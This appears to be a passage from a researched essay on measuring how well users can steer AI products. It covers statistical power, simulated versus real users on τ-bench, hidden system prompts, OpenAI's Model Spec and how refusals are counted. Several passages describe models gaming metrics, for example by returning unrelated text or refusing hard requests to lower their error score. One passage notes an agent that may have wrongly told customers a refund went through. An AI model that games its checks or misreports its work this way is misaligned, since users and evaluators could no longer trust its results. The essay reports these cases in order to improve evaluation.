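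No steering mechanism can remove the trade-off when a task contains more unpredictable decisions than the user is willing to make. If the choir volunteer hasn't said whether the singers will share rooms, the agent has to ask her, infer the answer from what it knows about the choir, or decide itself.

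## Using steerability metrics to design products

A company unsure whether its agent should ask users what they want, infer it or decide for them could build all three versions and release the one with the best steerability score. That only makes sense if the score predicts whether people reach their own goals, can distinguish a better design from a worse one, and is hard to raise without helping users. None of the existing measures clearly meets all of these requirements.

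| Measure | Does it predict success with users' own goals? | Can it tell designs apart? | How could a product raise it without helping users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one of the product's own outputs | Not established, because researchers assign the goals | Yes, with hundreds of people | By offering fewer possible outputs |
| Rewriting a text to a measured goal | Not established, because a template writes the requests | It compares models cheaply, but not interfaces | By satisfying the formulas with stray words |
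| Coverage over a conversation | Not established, because a script writes the requests | It compares models and types of input | By varying the output at random |
| Users' ratings of their own control | Only partly, because people misjudge their control | Often not, in small studies | By pleasing users without responding to them |

### Assigned goals and users' own goals

*GenCtrl* covers only what some input can achieve and explicitly excludes how a user should choose that input. A result in the controllable set may therefore depend on a prompt that few people would think of. This makes the measure more useful for ruling designs out than for showing that they will work for users. If none of the sampled inputs produces output in the top third of a formality scale, a designer shouldn't offer a slider that includes that third.

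Researchers could test whether scores on the copying task predict real success by having two groups use the same set of designs. One group would do the copying task. The other would pursue goals they had written down beforehand, and strangers would judge the results. If both groups' results ranked the designs in the same order, the copying task could replace the more expensive test. This would take more than a few designs, because two unrelated rankings of three designs match by chance one time in six. With five designs, they match one time in 120.

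A product team also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of goal. Chang and colleagues weighted rare and common combinations of goals equally, which helps to expose failures that affect few people. Suppose design A satisfies 80 percent of common requests and 40 percent of rare ones, while design B satisfies 70 percent of both. With equal weights, A scores 60 percent and B scores 70 percent. If common requests make up 90 percent of actual use, weighting by use raises A's score to 76 percent and leaves B's at 70 percent. A team should report both averages, since the one weighted by use could hide a design that fails the same minority of users every time.

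### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose one interface improves the result in 62 percent of sessions and another in 74 percent. These are roughly the figures for untrained and learned image suggestions in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each interface needs

$n = \dfrac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$

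independent sessions, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.62 and 0.74, $n$ is about 236, or 472 sessions in total. If the second interface improved only 68 percent of sessions, each would need about 990.

A study with 16 sessions per interface would detect the 12-point difference only about 11 percent of the time. Any statistically significant difference it found would be exaggerated, because the observed gap would have to be about 32 points to reach significance.

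Having the same 16 people repeat the task doesn't solve the problem, because one person's sessions resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of sessions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the required number of sessions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, 240 sessions from 16 people provide about as much information as 63 independent ones.

Having everyone try both interfaces can considerably reduce the number of participants needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. Even in the best case, where everyone who succeeds with the weaker interface also succeeds with the stronger one, the study still needs about 63 people.

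Studies with 16 people are still useful for finding out where users get stuck, and they can detect very large effects, such as the drop in effort from 6 to 2 with DimSteer's sliders. They are too small to reliably detect a 12-point difference in success. Even the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues has standard errors that correspond to roughly 98 independent sessions with untrained suggestions and 66 with learned ones. An experiment of that size would miss a real 12-point difference more often than it detected one.

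A company with millions of users can give two groups different versions of a product and collect 472 sessions in minutes, but it usually doesn't know what those users wanted. It can count how often they retried or downloaded a picture, but a user who stops retrying may have succeeded or given up. Academic researchers can assign participants a goal, but they often can't afford enough participants.

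### What to report with the score

A steerability score needs a blind baseline, because some improvement comes from luck. Suppose people using interface A raise their picture's similarity to the goal by 0.10, and blind rewriting with the same number of attempts raises it by 0.08. With interface B, people raise it by 0.08 and blind rewriting raises it by 0.02. Users of A end up with slightly better pictures, but they would have got most of the gain without directing anything. Users of B contributed 0.06 themselves, three times as much as users of A. A is the better choice for a team that cares only about the finished picture, but B is probably better if users need to respond to changing goals.

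More attempts give users a better chance of getting an acceptable picture. If each picture has a 20 percent chance of being acceptable, a user who sees five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one, and a user who sees ten has an 89 percent chance. A product that returns four pictures per request would show 20 in five requests, raising the chance to 99 percent. Researchers should therefore count pictures as well as requests, and record how long users spend comparing them.

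A product team has to consider range alongside the steerability score, because a poster generator with only 12 templates would do very well on the copying task even if the choir volunteer wanted none of them. The team could measure range by checking how closely each version of the product can match a fixed set of posters that people actually wanted.

### Raising the score without helping

Chang and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to avoid side effects, which are one part of their steerability measure. Its average side-effect share fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463, and its total steering error rose from 0.300 to 0.386. A company could therefore advertise a reduction in side effects while selling a model with more steering error overall.

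Rewarding only better calibration reduced the total error to 0.210, but side effects more than doubled. The version trained on the total error did better even on calibration. A team should therefore use the total error to choose between designs, and its separate parts to find out what went wrong.

A model can also get a low combined error without rewriting the original. If asked for a harder text, it could return an unrelated one with long words and sentences, which might match the target perfectly. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues had a language model check whether each rewrite was still a version of the original, and they reviewed by hand every response it rejected. They also removed refusals before calculating the scores.

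A model can also get a better score by refusing hard requests if the test leaves refusals out. Suppose a model has an error of 0.3 on 80 easy requests and 0.8 on 20 hard ones, for an average of 0.4. If it refuses the hard ones, its average error falls to 0.3. This didn't distort Chang and colleagues' main results, because their filter removed at most six of the 2,048 responses in any test. But two of OpenAI's reasoning models had so many refusals or cut-off responses that Chang and colleagues moved those models' results to an appendix. Anyone who publishes a score should also report the share of requests it leaves out.

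### Language models in place of users

Tests with hundreds of people are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. This can work well for some purposes. Vafa and colleagues trained their image suggestions on simulated users, and the suggestions helped real people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes an earlier system, AgentA/B, whose simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of an interface.

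Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. All of them played customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. One task was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

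The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their details at once, whereas a person might write only that she needed help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

Simulated users who supply every detail in the first message could bias a choice between designs. Suppose one agent asks good questions when a request is vague, and another just starts working. With these simulated users, the first agent has little to ask about, so the two may look equally good, even though asking could make a large difference with real users. Using the same simulator for both designs doesn't remove this bias.

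Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher by 55 percent of the length of the scale. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small test with 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance to them.

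The automatic scoring in τ-bench also disagreed with people. It checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in exactly the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that this check scored as failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the scoring misses much of what users care about. They are partly right, since a customer's problem can have more than one good solution. But customers can't see the database, and some may have believed an agent that wrongly told them a refund had gone through.

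*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. On the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. This 8.9-point gap is three quarters as large as the difference between the two image interfaces above.

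They then picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. This selection fixed the agent's average success rate across the levels at 50 percent with the simulated user. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2 percent. The two averages are close because large errors in both directions mostly cancel out.

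| Tasks | Success with the simulated user | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| A moderate level | 60% | 39.0% |

Part of the first gap may be an artifact. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time still has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. The same effect can't easily explain the second gap. The agent's overall success rate with this simulated user was about 68 percent, so tasks picked for a 60 percent rate should, if anything, have gone slightly better when repeated. However, each level had only three tasks.

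Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with simulated users could therefore release a product without noticing that it worked much worse for some customers.

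All of these participants were following instructions in a customer service task, so the exact gaps may not apply to someone designing a poster. Steerability tests also depend on the user pursuing a fixed goal. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that language models prompted to act as users have trouble sticking to the goals they receive. If a simulated user is told to get an image of an empty street but loses track of that goal, the test will count a crowd in the image as the image generator's failure.

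Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking stays the same. For a product team with ten designs, this could mean simulating all ten and testing the best two with 472 people, instead of testing all ten with 2,360. The team would be wise to include one of the rejected designs in the human test, because otherwise it wouldn't find out if the simulation had eliminated a good one.

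### Instructions the user can't see

A deployed product contains instructions from people other than the user. The company that trains the model builds some rules into it. A second company may build a product on that model and add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over what the user types. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, give the example of a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, the model should refuse, however well the user words the request.

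Most companies keep these prompts secret, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. They have some good reasons, such as making safety measures harder to get around. But users can't tell whether a limit comes from the model or from an instruction the company could easily delete. Some products let users write their own standing instructions, but these rank below the company's.

Neumann and colleagues analyzed published and leaked system prompts and surveyed 109 people about them. An overwhelming majority wanted to know what the prompts contained and to have meaningful ways to influence them, though what counted as meaningful depended on which behavior a prompt governed. Their priorities included protecting privacy and avoiding bias. The survey measured what people say they want, so it can't show that reading a system prompt would make anyone better at steering. A short list of what the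 product won't do might help the choir volunteer more than several pages of instructions to the model.

A steerability score can also become outdated when the system prompt changes. In July 2025, xAI changed the prompt for a feature of its chatbot Grok several times within a week, adding and removing instructions about political correctness, humor and whose opinions to rely on. A score from the start of that week might not have described the product at the end of it. Researchers who test a model through a programming interface may also test it without the system prompt ordinary users get. They should test the finished product where possible, and record the date and, if they can see it, the prompt.

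### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) describes a new version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls this value the foundation of its approach and defines it as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

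OpenAI's new Model Spec requires more than literal obedience, but it also rules out a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about her later opinion as her decision. This resembles the distinction between a system that predicts a user's goal and one the user can correct.

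Faithfulness to intent is harder to measure than obedience. Suppose the volunteer asks a chatbot to cut her announcement to 40 words, and it returns 55 because anything shorter would lose the date or the address. The 55-word version would count as miscalibration in the goal-space, although she may well prefer it. But crediting the model with good judgment would require knowing what she wanted, and a company could use "intent" to excuse almost any departure from her instructions. A fair test would let her repeat the request after the model explains the problem, and the model should then comply if she still wants 40 words.

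Mowshowitz considers the order of authority essentially unchanged. One exception is the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Users could not override it before, but now they can do so explicitly. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully live up to the Spec, which describes what the company intends, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' products.

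### Refusals and steering failures

An image generator can fail a user by refusing to draw Mario or by drawing a window on the wrong side of the street. Better steering might move the window, but only a change in the rules would produce Mario. A metric that counts both as failures could lead a team to redesign an interface that works well. Chang and colleagues' metric leaves out refusals, so it doesn't show how often the rules stop people.

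Suppose two products each satisfy 60 of 100 requests. The first refuses 25 and succeeds on 60 of the remaining 75, or 80 percent. The second refuses none and fails on 40. Their totals are the same, but the first company should examine its rules and the second its steering mechanisms. Reporting separate counts of refusals, failed attempts and successes would make this difference clear. Zhou and colleagues made a similar distinction in their participant survey, which offered separate answers for a task that failed and one that the shop's or airline's policy didn't allow.

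Some limits are harder to recognize than a refusal. A product might draw two unfamiliar plumbers instead of Mario and Luigi without explanation, which looks just like poor steering. The user may keep rewording her request, when a refusal with a reason would have saved her the trouble. The company can check for this by running the same request several times with and without the system prompt. If the right picture appears only without it, the system prompt is probably responsible. Outsiders usually can't run this test, and it won't detect limits that come from the model's training.

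Even a justified refusal reduces what the user can do, so any account of user control should include it. A steerability score can't show whether the rule behind the refusal is a good one.

### Scores and release decisions

Companies test models against their own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes testing how well a model follows each principle in the Spec, using difficult prompts written partly by models and reviewed by experts. This measures obedience to OpenAI's rules, which is different from steerability. A model that correctly refused to draw Mario would pass, and a model that followed every rule but kept putting the window on the wrong side might pass too.

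Researchers at Apple, Microsoft and Netflix have contributed to papers on steerability, but these papers are not evidence that any of the companies uses a steerability score to approve a release or choose between designs. To show that it does, a company would have to publish the score, the alternatives it compared and the decision that followed.
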